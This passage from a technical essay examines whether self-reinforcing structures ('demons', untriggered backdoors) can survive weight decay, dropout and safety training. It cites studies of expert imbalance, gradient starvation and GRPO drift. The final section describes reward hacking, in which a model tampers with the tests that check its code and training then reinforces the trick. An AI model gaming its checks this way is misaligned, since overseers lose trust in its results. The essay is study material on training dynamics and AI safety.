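*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.1 as the typical λ for training language models. With a step size of 3 × 10⁻⁴, an unused weight then loses 0.003% of its size per step, so it halves in about 23,000 steps and has 5% of its original size left after 100,000. The incoming and outgoing weights of an inactive ReLU unit both shrink, so the contribution it would make if it became active again halves twice as fast. Decay also closes the gate that gradient descent left open after removing the two-part parasite's signal.

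This decay is too slow to matter in a short run. Safety training of 1,000 steps with a step size of 10⁻⁵ and the same decay coefficient would shrink an untriggered backdoor's weights by only 0.1%. The step size usually drops late in training, which slows the decay further.

Even a weak gradient can stop weight decay from shrinking a weight. Under AdamW, a weight of size 1 keeps its size if its average gradient is at least a tenth of its typical gradient, noise included. Decay therefore removes weights that don't affect the loss, but has much less effect on a structure that lowers it, including a demon on the floor of its trough.

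An L2 penalty inside Adam shrinks idle weights much faster. If the penalty is the only source of gradient, Adam scales it up to a full step, and a weight of 1 shrinks almost to zero in about 3,300 steps. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as expected, Adam with an L2 penalty left 24% of the units in certain layers of a 30-million-parameter language model nearly unused, compared with 0.9% for AdamW.

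In Sager and colleagues' account, a neuron stays in use only if its gradient is large relative to the part of its update that doesn't come from the gradient, such as decay. This can become self-reinforcing, because a neuron with small outgoing weights receives a small gradient on its incoming weights, which then offsets less of the decay. In a small network trained on arithmetic, about 84 of the 256 neurons in the first layer ended up nearly unused. When they gave every neuron a gradient of the same size, the layer used almost all of them.

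The faded, nearly unused neurons later helped the network learn a new task. It took 652 passes through the data to switch from addition to subtraction, but 1,204 if the experimenters first deleted these neurons. Weight decay had emptied them rather than preserving something harmful in them, and the network could reuse them to learn.

### Decay in the one-wave toy

In the toy model, a penalty of λy²/2 pulls the dial back towards zero at a rate of λy. The wave's push grows with y², so it exceeds this pull only once y is large enough.

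Without noise, a weight decay λ above about 10⁻⁵ is enough to keep the dial from growing. The dial settles at a value below 1, and the demon forms only if something pushes the dial past a critical size. The noise in the original toy supplies such pushes, so decay there has to be much stronger than 10⁻⁵.

| Decay λ | Critical size of the dial | Typical spread of the dial from noise alone | Dial at which a trapped ball stops |
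|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 13 | 22 | 5,000 |
| 0.0005 | 63 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.001 | 117 | 7 | 500 |
| 0.0025 | 200 | 4 | 200 |

At a weight decay of λ = 0.0001, ordinary noise carries the dial past its critical size, so decay gives almost no protection. At 0.0005, a large enough push takes around 50 million steps to arrive on average, compared with 110,000 steps to capture without decay. Above 0.0025, there is no trap.

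The last column shows a drawback of weight decay, which is that the trapped ball can stop completely instead of continuing to move slowly. To hold the ball still, the wave has to cancel the pull of 1 along x. A wave with this slant then pushes y outwards with a force of 0.5, which decay balances when y = 0.5/λ. The wave is steep enough to cancel the pull only if y is at least 200, so no resting point exists when λ is above 0.0025.

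At λ = 0.001, the ball rests at y = 500. Setting y to zero there would raise the ordinary loss by about 1.1 but lower the penalty by 125. If the penalty counts as part of the loss, the demon has become a parasite, and it survives because any small move would increase this total loss.

Such a stop is unlikely to happen by itself. With steps of 0.2, the ball can settle only if y is below about 816. That requires a λ of at least 0.0006, and at that strength noise would almost never create the demon. The ball could still stop this way if the operators switched on or strengthened the decay after a demon had formed. These thresholds don't apply to real networks, where the pushes and distances differ and decay acts on every weight. In the toy, applying decay to x as well would stop the ball at x = 1/λ even without a demon.

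### How memorised answers fade

The best evidence that weight decay can dismantle a working structure comes from grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and fails on new ones, then learns the general rule much later. Most experiments use small networks and tasks such as modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) summarises two influential accounts. In one, a general circuit forms first, and then the memorised answers are cleaned up. In the other, memorising and general circuits compete, and decay favours the general one.

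*The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) illustrates the process with a model that has two weights and learns addition from the single example 1 + 1 = 2. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Starting from w₁ = −1 and w₂ = 1, gradient descent quickly reaches (0, 2), which fits the example but ignores the first number. Every pair of weights that adds up to 2 fits equally well, so the gradient of the loss is zero all along this line. Weight decay then moves the weights slowly along the line to the point closest to zero, (1, 1), which is ordinary addition. Musat proved that larger networks do much the same when decay is very weak. Once the training loss reaches zero, they move in the direction that shrinks the weights fastest without raising the loss.

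Stronger decay speeds this up. In *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026), networks learning two tasks at once took about 98,000 steps to grok with a decay of 0.1, took between 28,000 and 45,000 with 0.2 or 0.3, and never grokked without decay. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) found that the learning rate needed for grokking is roughly inversely proportional to the decay strength. The half-life of an unused weight likewise depends on the product of learning rate and decay strength.

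Jesse Hoogland's *Gradient surfing* (2023) tested whether weight decay helps only by keeping the network moving. If so, random motion among settings with equal loss should eventually find the general solution too. Hoogland added noise after each step, rewarded the network for moving away from its starting point, and simulated a particle wandering across the landscape. Lasting gains in test accuracy were at most about 5%. Pushing the weights to grow produced larger gains, but they didn't last. Hoogland concluded that shrinking the weights helps in itself. The experiments can't rule out that some other kind of noise would work, since grokking is sensitive to the training settings.

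However, decay isn't always necessary. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports grokking in modular arithmetic without any decay, while the weights grew. *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (2026) reports that switching decay off in a network that had already grokked a different task lowered its accuracy by only 0.009. In that network, decay continued to compress the solution after grokking but wasn't needed to keep it working.

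Weight decay can also remove a memorising circuit easily, because the network can replace it with a general circuit that does the same job using smaller weights. The memorising circuit isn't a parasite, since it doesn't raise the training loss. A demon that lowers the loss using small weights would have the same advantage over its rivals as the general circuit has over the memorising one.

### Dropout

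Dropout switches off units at random at each training step. In the version that University of Toronto lecture slides describe, each unit's output becomes zero with probability ρ. With ρ = 0.1, a structure that needs ten particular units at once would work only about 35% of the time.

One commenter on gradient hacking worried that this would reward a harmful circuit for building redundant copies of itself. Training does reward redundancy in useful circuits. With ρ = 0.1, a useful circuit that depends on one unit works 90% of the time, and a second copy raises this to 99%, so the gradient favours the copy. A second copy of a harmful circuit makes the harm occur more often, so the gradient works against it.

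Dropout also lets gradient descent act on redundant copies of a harmful circuit. In the earlier example, two such copies received no gradient when both were fully on. If dropout switches one off, the harm depends entirely on the other, so with ρ = 0.1 each copy receives an average gradient of 0.09.

The worry is more serious for a demon that lowers the current loss, because training would build copies of it as it does any useful circuit. Sager and colleagues found that dropout spreads a computation over more neurons. In related networks, they spread the computation with equal gradients instead of dropout, and had to delete 61 neurons rather than 23 to bring test accuracy below 50%, even when they chose the most damaging neuron each time. An operator who found such a demon would have to remove more of the network.

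## Self-reinforcing loops observed in trained networks

Positive feedback can arise even when every gradient is exact. Suppose two features of the data predict the target equally well. Each feature passes through its own chain of weights, and the product of those weights is the feature's strength. The network adds the two strengths, and the loss is half the squared difference between their sum and a target of 1. Every weight starts at 0.02 in the first chain and 0.01 in the second. Training follows the gradient in very small steps.

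| Weights in each chain | Shares at the start | Shares at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% and 33% | 50.5% and 49.5% |
| 2 | 80% and 20% | 80% and 20% |
| 3 | 89% and 11% | over 99.999% and under 0.001% |

With one weight per chain, both weights grow at the same rate, so the head start soon hardly matters. With two weights per chain, each weight grows in proportion to its own size. The first chain's weights stay twice as large as the second's, so the first feature stays four times as strong. With three weights per chain, each weight grows in proportion to its own square, like the dial in the one-wave toy. The reciprocals of the weights then fall at equal speed, starting from 50 in the first chain and 100 in the second. When the first chain's reciprocals reach 1, the second's are still at 51, so the second chain's weights are only about 0.02 and their product is less than 0.00001.

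The winning feature does no harm in this example because it fits the target perfectly. But suppose the first feature is present in only 90% of the examples and the second in all of them. With three weights per chain, a network that had only the second feature would learn it in about 100 units of time (step size times number of steps). When both are available, the first takes over after about 55 units and cuts the loss from 0.5 to 0.05. This removes most of the error that was strengthening the second feature, which then doesn't take over until about 500 units.

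Between 100 and 500, the loss is higher than it would have been if the network had never learned the first feature, although deleting that feature at any point would raise the loss further. A demon does the same kind of harm, but here the harm is temporary because the other 10% of the examples keep strengthening the second feature.

### Features that starve each other

*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) studied a similar contest in classifiers trained with cross-entropy, their usual loss. With two classes, the size of the gradient on the network's score for an example equals the probability the network gives to the wrong class. This is 0.5 for an undecided network and 0.01 for one that is 99% sure of the right answer. If one quickly learned feature makes the network that sure, every other feature in the example receives a fiftieth of the original gradient. *On the Learning Dynamics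 of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for frequent features slowing the learning of rarer ones.

Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. The colour of each image matched its label 80% or 90% of the time in training, but only 10% of the time in testing. The network relied on colour, so it reached 91.1% accuracy in training and only 23.7% in testing. Adding a penalty on large output scores, which stops the network's confidence from rising so high that the gradient disappears, raised test accuracy to 68.4% and lowered training accuracy to 70.0%. The researchers tuned the penalty with access to the test conditions, so developers without that access might gain less.

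In another test, networks were trained to tell blond hair from dark hair in celebrity photographs. Blond men made up only 0.85% of the training images. The standard network classified about 40% of blond men correctly, compared with 83% for a network trained with a version of the penalty.

This harm does not show up in the training loss. In the colour test, standard training fitted the training data better than the penalised version did. The harm appears only on data that differ from the training data. Pezeshki and colleagues suggest that when new data resemble the training data, ignoring the weaker features may even protect a network from overfitting.

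Features clearly compete in gradient starvation, but they need not reinforce themselves. The paper's proof that a stronger feature starves a weaker one covers two features in a simplified network whose output is a linear function of its parameters. In such a network, as with chains of one weight, already using a feature doesn't make the network learn it faster. In a deep network, the chains of weights could make this happen.

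### Circuits that compete and cooperate

Whole circuits can compete too. Networks that learn modular addition often arrange the numbers around circles. With 59 numbers, there are 29 possible circles, each placing different numbers next to each other. *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (Ding, Guo and colleagues, 2024) found that a randomly initialised network contains a faint trace of every circle, but only three to five circles survive training.

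A circle with a strong initial trace is more likely to survive. The correlation between initial strength and survival rate was 0.85, across ten sets of starting values with 50 training runs each. When Ding and colleagues made one circle's trace much stronger than the others, it survived nearly every time. But in another experiment they reduced all but two of the traces almost to zero, and training sometimes revived one of the faint ones.

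Weight decay drives this competition. Without it, all the circles survived and the network failed on new examples. As weight decay increased from zero, the number of surviving circles gradually fell. The survivors also depend on each other. When Ding and colleagues removed all but one circle, the network could not do the task. Keeping two still left a considerable loss, and keeping three brought the loss close to zero. Nothing in the experiments suggests that the winning circles kept the network from a better solution.

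In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) studied a case in which one strategy dominated early in training and another later replaced it. They trained small transformers, the type of network used for language models, to label handwritten characters. Each training sequence showed two characters with their labels, then a third to label. The third always belonged to the same class as one of the first two, and each class kept the same label throughout training.

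The network could solve this by copying the label of the matching character, a form of in-context learning. It could also follow a hybrid strategy, which uses the label learned in training but relies on finding that label in the sequence. In-context learning dominated at first. The two strategies coexisted from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, and then the hybrid dominated.

The strategies share a circuit in the network's second layer but require the first layer to do different things. This sharing helps in-context learning to develop. A new network learned very slowly on data that only in-context learning could solve, but it learned quickly when Singh and colleagues gave it the second layer of a network that had ended up with the hybrid. However, a fully developed hybrid also blocks in-context learning, which then never appeared even on data that normally produced it.

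Singh and colleagues reproduced the takeover with a mathematical model in which each strategy has three parts that are multiplied, like the chains of three weights. In this model, the slower strategy eventually takes over because it can reach a lower loss, so the network doesn't get stuck with the faster one. In-context learning may still interfere slightly with the hybrid, which briefly got worse as in-context learning formed, in both the model and the transformer. In-context learning lasted when the matching character was exactly the same image as the third one, because this removed its disadvantage.

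### Attention sinks

A feedback loop can continue long after the loss has stopped improving. Attention heads in transformers copy information from one token (a word or part of a word) to a later one. Each head gives every available token a weight, and the weights must add up to 1. When a head has nothing useful to copy, it usually puts most of the weight on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink.

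Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, explain attention sinks by two effects that strengthen each other. If a head's contribution would only make the prediction worse, the gradient moves the head's attention to a token that passes on little. Once a token receives much of this attention, whatever it passes on harms the prediction more, so the gradient shrinks what it passes on. They proved each effect in a simplified model while holding the other fixed.

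A one-layer transformer trained on a small artificial language had almost no avoidable error left after 1,000 steps, but its attention sink kept getting stronger until about step 100,000. In the simplified model, the score that attracts attention to the sink grows as half the natural logarithm of training time. Total training time must therefore grow about 7.4-fold for each increase of 1 in the score, so the loop keeps slowing down.

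Guo and colleagues found the same pattern in OLMo, an openly available language model. Sinks make models harder to compress, but they don't seem to raise the loss. In the simplified model, every point where the loop stops has the lowest possible loss. The loop depends on the rule that the attention weights add up to 1. When Guo and colleagues dropped this rule in the one-layer transformer, no sink formed and the network still learned the task.

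### Favoured experts

The best-documented harmful loop occurs in mixture-of-experts models. Some layers of these models contain many small networks, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. The layer multiplies each selected expert's output by a weight from the router and adds the results. Such a model can have very many parameters but use only a small share of them on each token.

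In *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017) observed that the router tended to keep selecting the same few experts. They called this imbalance "self-reinforcing" because those experts train faster, so the router selects them even more. To measure the effect, they trained a language model with 256 experts, 4 active for each word, and tried several extra loss terms that penalise imbalance.

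| What the extra terms equalise | Perplexity on test text | Load on the busiest expert, relative to the average |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 39.8 | 17.8 |
| The experts' total weights | 35.6 | 1.47 |
| The number of words per expert | 35.7 | 1.15 |
| Both | 35.6 | 1.14 |

Without the extra terms, the busiest expert handled about 28% of all words, compared with an average of 1.6%. The unbalanced model had eight times as many experts as a balanced model with 32. The imbalance cancelled the benefit of those additional experts, and the model performed no better than the smaller one, which had a perplexity of 39.7. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per word, so lower is better.

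These extra terms push training away from the direction that lowers the task loss fastest, yet the model ends up better at the task. The figures are for test text rather than training loss, but a model that leaves most of its experts idle is short of capacity, which normally raises both training and test loss. The favoured experts do harm by keeping the other experts from learning, but they aren't parasites, because deleting them would raise the loss.

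The same feedback can be useful. Shazeer and colleagues observed that the router's choices become more varied as the experts specialise, which they called a "virtuous cycle". Designers therefore want to prevent a few experts from taking over without removing the feedback that makes experts differ.

### What a hard choice hides from the gradient

Backpropagation computes gradients only for the parts of the network that ran. If the router doesn't send a token to an expert, that expert has no effect on the output, so its parameters receive no gradient from that token.

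The router's gradient is incomplete too. Suppose three experts have scores of 2.0, 1.5 and 1.4, and the router takes the top two. A tiny change in the third score doesn't change the output, so its derivative is zero even if the third expert would have given a perfect answer. Raising that score by slightly more than 0.1 would replace the second expert with the third and make the loss jump, but the derivative doesn't reflect that jump. If the router took only the top expert and made the chosen weights add up to 1, the single weight would always be 1 and the router would receive no gradient.

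Each derivative here is exact, but credit assignment is still weak because an expert receives credit only on tokens the router sends it. Unlike Eurisko's H59, an expert cannot assign itself credit, but when it improves, the router tends to send it more tokens, and so it receives more gradient.

The loop can also arise without hard choices. Shazeer and colleagues report that David Eigen and colleagues described the same imbalance in 2013, in layers that did not limit each input to a few experts. When a layer uses all its experts, each one's gradient is proportional to the router's weight for it, so a favoured expert still learns faster. In *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router*, Kiselev (2026) reduced the problem to two experts. Using an expert reinforces the router's preference for it, while the preference also decays. Equal use can become unstable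 in this model.

A neglected expert recovers slowly even if it has become the better choice. Xu, Deng and Zeng (2026) calculated the recovery time in *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models*. The router's probabilities come from a softmax, so when an expert's probability x is small, the gradient on its score is proportional to x. A change in the score then changes x in proportion to x as well. With two experts, x therefore grows at a rate proportional to x², as in the chains of three weights. If the neglected expert has a constant advantage of 1, returning to 50% takes about 54 units of time from 1% and about 506 from 0.1%.

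With more experts, recovery can be much faster. If the most used of the other experts are also the worst, recovery time may grow only with the logarithm of 1/x. Xu and colleagues also proved that no expert's probability reaches zero in a simplified model where the experts can learn freely. A probability can stay close to zero for a long time, though, when the experts learn slowly.

### How designers restore the balance

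*Slicing and Dicing* (2026) explains that routers without extra mechanisms still usually send tokens, and therefore gradient, to only a small subset of the experts.

The usual remedy is still to add a term to the loss. For n experts, a common version is n times the sum of fᵢPᵢ, where fᵢ is the fraction of tokens sent to expert i and Pᵢ is the router's average probability for that expert. With four experts and one choice per token, the term is 1 if tokens and probability are spread equally across the experts, and 4 if one expert gets all of both. Since fᵢ is a count, the gradient acts through Pᵢ, and it lowers Pᵢ most strongly for the experts that receive the most tokens.

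*The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the balancing term has two aims: to stop a few experts from taking over, and to keep the hardware evenly loaded. Even loading matters because developers often spread the experts over many processors, and the rest have to wait for the busiest one. But the model may learn best if some experts handle more text than others, and a balancing term that is too strong interferes with learning to predict text.

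The effect of balancing also depends on the sample over which balance is measured. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail* (a title unrelated to Wentworth's demons), found that most open-source training programs for these models calculated the balancing term on groups of only a few texts. If a group consisted of computer code, the term pushed the router to spread the code evenly over all the experts, so no expert could specialise in it. When Qiu and colleagues measured balance over the whole batch instead, the average perplexity of a 15-billion-parameter model fell from 5.78 to 5.60, and experts began to specialise by subject.

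The improvement came from the variety of the texts, not their number. In a smaller model, Qiu and colleagues measured balance on random samples with as many tokens as the original groups, but drawn from the whole batch. Perplexity was 8.041, almost the same as with the whole batch (8.038) and clearly better than with the original groups (8.167).

*Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes a newer method that needs no balancing term. Each expert has a bias that affects which experts the router chooses but not how the layer combines their outputs. After each batch, the method lowers the bias by 0.001 for experts that received more tokens than average and raises it by the same amount for those that received fewer. This is negative feedback, like a thermostat's, and it comes from outside the gradient. In a model with 1 billion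 parameters, the busiest expert's load was 4% above average, compared with 72% in a model trained with a balancing term. Perplexity was also slightly lower, at 9.50 instead of 9.56. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the method in its DeepSeek-V3 model, according to *Binary-Integer-Programming Based Algorithm for Expert Load Balancing in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2025).

*Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026) reports that the original rule for adjusting biases did not keep the brain-imaging model's experts well balanced. Its developers made each adjustment proportional to the imbalance, kept the average bias at zero and capped the size of the biases. Qiu and colleagues found that biases also work much better when the program measures balance over the whole batch.

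Another approach, expert-choice routing, guarantees balance by having each expert select the same number of tokens. But each selection then depends on later tokens, which a language model is supposed to predict. Wang and colleagues calculated that a nine-layer model with 16 experts could leak 50 bits per token this way, enough to identify the next token.

All these methods change which experts receive tokens, but an expert still receives no training signal from tokens sent elsewhere. DenseMixer, described in *ProbMoE* (2026), addresses this by using every expert's output on every token during training and treating the router's hard choice as if it had a simple derivative. Gradients can then reach all the experts, while the finished model still runs only a few per token. The method requires extra computation during training, and its gradient is only approximate.

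### The cases against the four-part test

The table applies the four-part test for a demon to each case. The last column compares the training loss with what it would have been if the pattern had never formed.

| Case | Strengthens itself? | Competes? | Exploits a flaw in the search? | Leaves the loss worse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-weight chains, with the leading feature missing from 10% of examples | Yes | Yes | Yes, the reliance on local slopes | For a time |
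| Gradient starvation | Not in the simplified theory | Yes | No | No |
| Circles in modular addition | Probably | Yes, but survivors also cooperate | No sign of it | No sign of it |
| In-context learning and the hybrid | Probably | Yes, but they share a circuit | Perhaps, since the faster strategy comes first | Briefly at most |
| Attention sinks | Yes, ever more slowly | Tokens compete for attention | No | No |
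| Expert imbalance without correction | Yes | Yes | Yes, the missing credit for idle experts | Yes, judging by test perplexity |

Of the cases from trained networks, only expert imbalance plausibly meets all four conditions. It is good evidence that gradient descent can support a harmful loop in a real network, even though backpropagation calculates every derivative correctly. The dead neurons that Dewulf and colleagues found in models trained with Muon resemble expert imbalance. Dormant units and stochastic collapse waste capacity, but there is no clear evidence that either involves a loop.

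Even expert imbalance is a weak example of Wentworth's secondary optimiser. The winning experts are mostly those that pulled ahead early, and there is no evidence that better ways of steering the router keep replacing earlier ones. Shazeer and colleagues describe the unbalanced state as a local minimum and report that Eigen and colleagues avoided it with a constraint applied only at the start of training. A demon that kept developing new ways to exploit the search would probably return once such a constraint ended.

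The missing credit in these models also results from their design. In a network without routers, every active part receives a gradient from every example. The sceptics' argument is therefore stronger for such networks, although a feature can still delay a better one in them, as the three-weight chains show.

### Loops that nobody has noticed

One objection to this evidence is that researchers can report only the loops they notice. Each observed case involves something easy to measure, such as the number of tokens per expert or the strength of each circle. A loop among billions of unlabelled weights might show up only as a slightly higher loss, and nobody would know how low the loss could have been.

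The balancing error that Qiu and colleagues found gives this objection some support. The error made models worse under the default settings of widely used software, which became clear when they trained otherwise similar models with a different rule. Although the error was not a feedback loop, a harmful loop with an effect of that size could easily go unnoticed too.

Selective reporting can make loops look more harmful than they usually are. Engineers have a strong reason to investigate a failure that slows their hardware, but much less reason to investigate a loop that helps a network specialise. The reported cases therefore can't show how common loops are or what share of them do harm.

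If hidden demons were common and raised the loss substantially, and chance decided which ones formed, training runs that differ only in their random starting points would probably reach noticeably different losses. Similar losses would count against such demons, but wouldn't rule out a loop that forms in every run, as expert imbalance tends to do without correction. To detect that kind of loop, experimenters would have to suppress a suspected one in one of two otherwise identical runs and compare the losses, as Shazeer and colleagues did with expert imbalance.

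## When the model's behaviour shapes its own training

Expert imbalance and the other loops in trained networks arose on data that stayed the same whatever the network did. Millidge's case against parasites assumes such data. In the Conjecture post, Millidge allows that reinforcement learning gives a gradient hacker "another route", because a model's outputs can steer its future training data in ways that strengthen the hacker. The same applies when a program selects new training examples based on the model's behaviour.

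The difference matters most for unlikely answers. When a language model learns to predict a fixed text, the next word is in the data even if the model gave it a probability of only 1%, and the gradient towards that word is especially strong. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses and learns from the rewards they earn. If it gives a good answer 1% of the time, only about one response in a hundred provides any information about that answer. A neglected expert similarly gets little training signal because it is rarely used.

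### One reward for every token

Reinforcement learning tries to raise the average reward, so its loss is the average reward with a minus sign. Backpropagation can't supply the slope of the reward, because the model picks each token at random and a checker that marks answers right or wrong has no slope. The policy gradient gets round this by making rewarded responses more likely. For a response y with reward r, the parameters θ become

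θ + η(r − b)∇log π(y),

where η is the step size, π(y) is the probability that the model gives to the response, and b is a baseline, a reference level that the program subtracts from the reward. The logarithm of π(y) is a sum with one term per token, so the update multiplies every token's gradient by the same number, r − b.

Many developers use GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which samples a group of responses to the same prompt. To get each response's advantage, it subtracts the group's average reward from the response's reward and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that every token in a response gets the same advantage. If two responses out of eight are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If a correct response of 1,000 tokens includes a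 pointless detour and a slip that the model later corrected, the tokens in both also get 1.73.

Backpropagation still gives exact derivatives here, but of log π(y), the log-probability the model assigns to a response y. Averaged over every response the model could write, the plain update follows the slope of the average reward. The pushes on a detour that is equally common in right and wrong responses then cancel out, though they usually don't within a group of eight responses. The resulting noise adds to the noise from sampling data, and it depends on what the model tends to write.

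### A choice that doesn't affect the reward

Suppose a model starts each answer with either "First" or "So", and the reward is always 1. Let p be the probability of "First", which the model computes from a trainable score z as 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). With no baseline and a step size of 0.1, choosing "First" raises z by 0.1(1 − p), and choosing "So" lowers z by 0.1p. Every update makes the word the model just chose more likely.

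The average change in z is zero, even though this looks like a feedback loop. At p = 0.9, the model chooses "First" nine times out of ten and raises z by 0.01 each time. The other time, it chooses "So" and lowers z by 0.09, which cancels the nine increases. z therefore wanders at random. Starting from even odds, it takes about 2,400 updates on average until one of the words has a probability of 90%, and about 24,000 until one has 99%. At 99%, the changes are small and z needs about 25 times as many updates to wander a given distance as it did at the start, so the choice can stay lopsided for a very long time.

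A baseline of 1 removes the problem, because r − b is then always zero. GRPO's baseline automatically has the same effect when all the responses to a prompt earn the same reward.

The remedy is less complete when some answers are right and others wrong for reasons unrelated to the first word, because that word still gets a random push from each response. GRPO doesn't reduce these pushes. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the advantages an average square of exactly 1 in any group with both right and wrong answers, so z wanders as fast as it would with a constant reward of 1, no baseline and the same group size. With groups of eight, reaching 99% takes about 190,000 updates.

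Biologists call the equivalent process genetic drift. *Fitness Uniform Optimization* explains that, without enough mutation, a finite population eventually converges on a single genome even if nothing selects for it. *General Univariate Estimation-of-Distribution Algorithms* (2022) describes the same effect in search programs that adjust a probability for each bit of a solution. If a bit makes no difference, its probability still moves towards 0 or 1 and tends to stay there. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) compares the random fluctuations in GRPO to genetic drift. These fluctuations shrink with the square root of the group size and vanish near the extremes.

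Drift alone can't produce a demon, since it doesn't favour the common word on average. In a network, the rare word also never quite disappears, so it can come back without a mutation.

### How a head start grows

The balance no longer holds when some answers are wrong. Suppose a model can give two correct answers, A and B, or a wrong one, and each answer has its own trainable score. The slope of the average reward with respect to an answer's score is that answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the average.

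| | A (correct) | B (correct) | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability at the start | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Slope for its score | 0.16 | 0.08 | −0.24 |
| Probability once 99% of answers are correct | 88% | 11% | 1% |

A and B are equally good, but A's score rises twice as fast because A is twice as common. Its lead grows from 2:1 to about 8:1, and would keep growing if training continued. These figures assume tiny steps along the exact gradient, so noise has no effect. The mathematics is the same as for the chains of three weights, where a small head start also led to near-total dominance.

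Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, call this a self-reinforcing collapse. They tested it with GRPO on a toy model with 20 possible outputs, 3 of them correct. When the correct outputs started with probabilities in the ratio 4:2:1, the model collapsed onto the most probable one in all five runs. When they started with equal probabilities, each run still collapsed onto one output within 300 steps, but which one depended on chance. It was the first output in three runs and each of the others in one.

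Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, conclude instead that under GRPO, correct answers keep their relative shares on average and only sampling noise erodes diversity. The disagreement seems to come from how each analysis models a training step. Lochab and colleagues follow the gradient on the scores, as in the table. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar use equations from evolutionary biology in which equally good answers grow by the same percentage, so A would stay exactly twice as common as B. A real network matches neither model closely, because its different answers depend on mostly the same parameters.

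Large models do lose diversity. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a run in which a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 in 250 steps. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) found a sharp early drop in entropy under standard GRPO and tested three remedies, all of which helped somewhat.

Researchers still disagree about why entropy falls. *UloRL* (2025) attributes the fall to repeated training on tokens the model has already mastered. Entropy rose instead when the update excluded such tokens in rewarded responses. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that entropy also depends on the variety of the training data, how far each update may move a probability, and whether the model learns from responses that an older version of it wrote. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective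 on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) points to random errors that build up over a long run.

The lost diversity reduces how many problems a model can solve when it gets many attempts. Lochab and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems with GRPO, then with a modified version that divides the same total credit among the correct responses but gives more of it to the rarer ones. Averaged over five tests, both trained models solved about 34% of problems on a single attempt, but with 64 attempts the GRPO model solved 68.4% and the other solved 73.2%. On a smaller model, the modified version raised the 64-attempt score by 3.5 points but lowered single-attempt accuracy by 2 points.

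### When the worse option wins

So far the competing answers have been equally good, but training can also settle on a worse one. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) showed this. In its simplest example, a program repeatedly chooses between an option that always gives a reward of 1 and one that always gives 0. The example uses a natural policy gradient, which in this case divides each update by the probability of the chosen option, and sets the baseline to −1.

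With that baseline, even a reward of 0 counts as better than expected, so each update makes the chosen option more likely. On average, the update still moves towards the better option by the same amount at every step. But if the program happens to pick the worse option several times early on, it soon almost stops trying the better one. Of 100 runs at each step size, 5 got stuck on the worse option with the smallest steps, 14 with larger steps and 22 with the largest. Chung and colleagues describe a "vicious cycle" in which bad updates lead to worse policies, which lead to worse updates.

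The trap depends on the details of the update. Any baseline between 0 and 1 makes every update favour the better option, and Chung and colleagues proved a more reassuring result for the plain policy gradient. Reducing noise does not always help, though. With three options, they found a case where the least noisy baseline can lead to the wrong option, while a noisier one always leads to the right one. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) likewise suggests that a good baseline may help mainly by making the program commit less quickly.

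In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) found something similar in language models. They trained models of 150 million parameters from scratch on mathematical text that included solved problems in several recognisable formats, then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. The models quickly converged on a single format, usually the one in which they had been most accurate.

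One model at first wrote mostly in the format of a dataset called OpenMathInstruct1, although it was more accurate in the format of another, TinyGSM. Reinforcement learning moved it almost entirely to the less accurate format, and its overall accuracy dropped. Starting with most answers in that format wasn't enough to cause this. Another model, which had seen half as much OpenMathInstruct1 data, began with 62% of its answers in that format and 28% in TinyGSM's, yet switched to TinyGSM's within one pass through the problems. Zhao and colleagues don't explain why the two models ended up with different formats, so the failure is consistent with a self-reinforcing loop but doesn't prove one.

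### Habits that earn rewards

Other loops start when a model's habit earns reward that its designers never meant to give. In reward hacking, a model raises its reward without doing the task, for example by tampering with the tests that check its code. If the trick works, training makes the model use it more often, which earns more reward.

A hack has to appear once before training can reinforce it. If a model hacks in one of every thousand responses, a group of 8 responses contains a hack 0.8% of the time, and a group of 64 about 6% of the time. GRPO also strongly reinforces rare successes. A single rewarded response has an advantage of about 7.9 in a group of 64, compared with 2.6 in a group of 8. *SimHack* (2026) found that sampling more responses per prompt can make hacking start earlier. Giving the model easy problems first can have the same effect, possibly because honest successes on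 the later, harder problems are then too rare to compete with the hack.

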